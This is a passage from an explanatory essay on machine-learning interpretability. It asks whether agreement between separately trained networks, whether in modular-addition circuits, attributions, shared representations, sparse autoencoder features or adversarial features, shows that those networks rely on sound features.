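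If a and b are the inputs and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the two methods score a possible answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

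Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by removing circles. A Pizza network restricted to one circle was right on 32.8% of the sums and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles was right on all of them. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores from single circles, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out sums, though only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

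McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different these methods are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both follow one template, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the sum down to a set of nearby possibilities, and combining a few groups singles out the answer. The number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

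Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock method does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original study and examined the signals entering the neurons after the attention layer. In both, the signals for a single spacing formed the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They also compared 703 trained networks and found the two designs nearly indistinguishable in which pairs of numbers activated their neurons most. In a third design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the signals formed the surface of a doughnut. They count this as the same family of solutions because the disc is a flat projection of the doughnut.

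Part of the dispute is about how closely two networks' computations must match to count as the same, since two programs can sort a list by the same general strategy and still differ line by line. The teams also measured different things, since the original study relied mainly on the networks' output scores and the later one on signals earlier in the computation. The unifying account also doesn't fit every network. It assumes that neurons respond in smooth waves, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned nearly square waves.

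Which account is right may not matter for soundness. This clock has only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so if a network adds every pair correctly, there is no other input on which its method could fail. Two networks can therefore use different features that are both sound, and an internal difference is not in itself a reason to distrust the answer they share.

### Identical labels with different attributions

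A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's answer. Many attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a part of the input changed slightly. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proved that two classifiers can give the same label to every possible input and still have almost entirely different gradients.

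The proof constructs the second classifier from any suitable function unrelated to the first classifier. It adds a constant large enough to make the function positive wherever the first classifier outputs "yes", and subtracts one large enough to make it negative wherever the first classifier outputs "no", so the labels match everywhere. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so the second classifier's gradients still come from the unrelated function, except in a thin strip near the boundary between the two outputs.

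This shows what is possible but not what training usually produces, so Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks for each dataset, differing only in their seed. They compared the five inputs with the highest attributions in each network. As a baseline, they compared one network's attributions for two different cases.

| Dataset | Two networks, same case | One network, two different cases |
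|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 27% | 20% |
| Seizure detection | 12% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 76% | 55% |
| Adult income | 83% | 46% |

For German credit risk, two networks shared little more than one of their top five inputs. For seizures, two networks' attributions for the same recording were no more alike than one network's attributions for two different recordings. But the comparison included every test case, even those on which the networks disagreed, and they disagreed often about German credit. Some of the difference in attributions may therefore come from those disagreements.

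It is also unclear how much a difference in gradients indicates about soundness. The two classifiers in the proof agree on every input, including every separating input, so neither can be right where the other is wrong. Their gradients differ because a gradient describes small changes in a score, and most small changes do not alter the label. In the experiments, averaging attributions over an ensemble made them more consistent, but ten networks that all use the token would also have consistent attributions.

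### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The strongest argument that internal convergence is meaningful comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like different shadows of the same objects, so an image model and a language model might develop similar representations even though neither has seen the other's data.

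Testing this requires a measure that works for models with completely different inputs. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, then listed each picture-caption pair's nearest neighbors in each model's representation. Alignment is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs. If each list for a picture of a beagle and its caption has ten neighbors, and three neighbors appear on both lists, the score for that pair is 0.3.

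Huh and colleagues found that among 78 image models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more aligned with image models, but the score, which measures the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common, reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a set of about a thousand items, so the overlap is far above chance, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbors still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

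Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models can get closer to the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The first is also some reason to expect sound features. A metal token in a scan may help to predict pneumonia at one hospital, but it is little use for finding fractures or describing the scan in words. The tendency toward simple solutions can work against soundness. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, it led every network to use the same easy feature instead of better ones. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that shortcuts may be effective for a special purpose, and that their argument covers only systems trained to do well on many tasks.

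### Whether the convergence is real

Some of the measured convergence may be an artifact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher on common similarity measures even if their representations are unrelated. Some measures give pure noise a higher score when layers are wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which makes 1,200 pairs for models with 30 and 40 layers, and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

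Their correction shuffles which picture goes with which caption and repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles, the level that only 5% of the scores exceed becomes the new zero. If s is the original score, t is this level and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is:

(s − t)/(1 − t)

A score of 0.30 would become 0.125 if shuffled data often reached 0.20, and any score below 0.20 would become zero.

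Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure that compares all the similarities between items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the overlap of nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

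This conclusion is also disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a real trend, so wider convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming, though it too notes that the measures are inconsistent.

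Measured agreement also depends on the size of the collection. In a thousand pictures, the closest match to a beagle may be the only other dog, and almost any two models would find it. A collection of millions contains many beagles, so two models can more easily differ on which is closest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the collection grew from 1,024 items to millions, image and language models agreed less about a small, fixed number of nearest neighbors, while agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable. Agreement between image and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the collection. They therefore seem to agree on broad categories more than on fine detail.

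None of these measures identifies the property that makes two items neighbors. If two pneumonia networks both place scans from the same hospital close together, their neighbor overlap will be high because they recognize the hospital. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns, on philosophical grounds, that the hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation. Shuffling the pairs does not solve this problem because it removes only chance similarity and leaves any real regularity in place, including a misleading one.

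### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

Neighbor overlap compares whole layers. To compare individual features in language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a long list of candidate features, using only a few for any one piece of text. A candidate might be active only on legal language or only on city names. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that such methods assume the underlying representation is sparse, so that only a few of its elements matter for any one input.

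A researcher can match features between two models by running both on the same text and pairing the candidate features that are active in the same places. If two autoencoders were trained on one model, the researcher can also compare the candidates' directions in the layer.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed, which makes comparisons between language models difficult. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 candidate features on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only about 30% of the features had a counterpart across seeds. When a feature from one language model has no counterpart in another, the reason may therefore be only that the autoencoders divided up the same information differently.

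A match is stronger evidence that two models have something in common, but with so many candidates, some will match by chance. A shuffled comparison like the one Gröger and colleagues used would show how many. Even a match that isn't due to chance can pair two different properties if they occur together in the text, as the patch and the token do in the scans.

### Shared features that people cannot see

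Some shared features are real and useful but easy to disrupt. A network can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for people to see. The same alteration often fools other networks, including networks with different architectures. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, attributes this to changes in features that people do not notice but that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

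In the main experiment, the team altered training photographs from CIFAR-10 so that a trained network classified each one as the next class on the list. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to people, but the network classified it as a frog, and the team labelled it "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. If the new network had learned only from what people can see in the pictures, it would have classified ordinary dogs as frogs and been wrong nearly every time. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

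The ordinary photographs were separating inputs because their visible and invisible features pointed to different labels. The result shows that the invisible features carry information about the class, and that one network can learn them from alterations made to fool another. In a further test of several architectures, those that learned best from the altered pictures also tended to be fooled most often by the original network's alterations. This suggests that the architectures shared these features to different degrees.

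Whether such features are unsound depends on the intended use. They predict the label in new photographs from the same source, so they are not like a token that works at only one hospital. They may be sound for sorting holiday pictures. They are unsound for a system that has to resist deliberate tampering, because someone can reverse them without changing what the picture shows. They may also be unsound for a system that has to work with a new camera or compressed images, but each feature would have to be tested separately. A feature that people cannot see may be sound or unsound. For example, doctors might well miss a faint pattern in a scan that indicates disease at every hospital.

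Because separately trained networks with different architectures learn these features, they are a difficulty for anyone who treats convergence as a sign of soundness.

### Showing which feature drives the answer

Researchers can find out whether a shared feature matters only by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. One such test removed circles from the addition networks. In another, Yang and Park transplanted representations between city models, which improved answers on new combinations, but copying predictions did not.

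*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) examines why interventions can distinguish systems that comparing answers cannot. Two systems could add on a clock with p hours and give identical answers with identical confidence, even though one uses a table with a separate entry for every pair of numbers and the other applies a single rule. Changing one entry in the table affects one sum, while changing the rule affects every sum. The table allows p²(p − 1) independent changes to the system's predictions, and the rule allows only p − 1. When p is 11, that is 1,210 for the table and 10 for the rule.

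Measurements on trained networks matched these counts, but in the smaller cases networks with random weights matched them too. The counts therefore reflect which changes a researcher allows, not what a network has learned. In a second test, closer to a search for features, Lžičař built transformers from known programs, so the directions carrying each intermediate step were known in advance, and blocked a step to see how the output changed. The correct directions predicted the change almost perfectly on held-out sequences. Incorrect directions taken from other steps had a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. At the final output, however, every random pair did as well as the correct one. The test also required knowing the program, which nobody does for an ordinary trained network.

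An intervention can show that models depend on a shared feature, but not that the feature is sound. Suppose a researcher finds a matching feature in all ten pneumonia networks, erases it, and sees every diagnosis change. The networks clearly depend on the feature, but the feature could still be the token. The researcher also needs scans on which the lung and the token conflict, to see which of the two the feature follows and whether the diagnosis follows the feature. Looking inside the models does not remove this need, since the probes that Gorbett and colleagues trained on models' internal representations still accepted many of the same false claims. Without both the intervention and the separating inputs, we have the same reason to doubt a shared internal feature as a shared answer.
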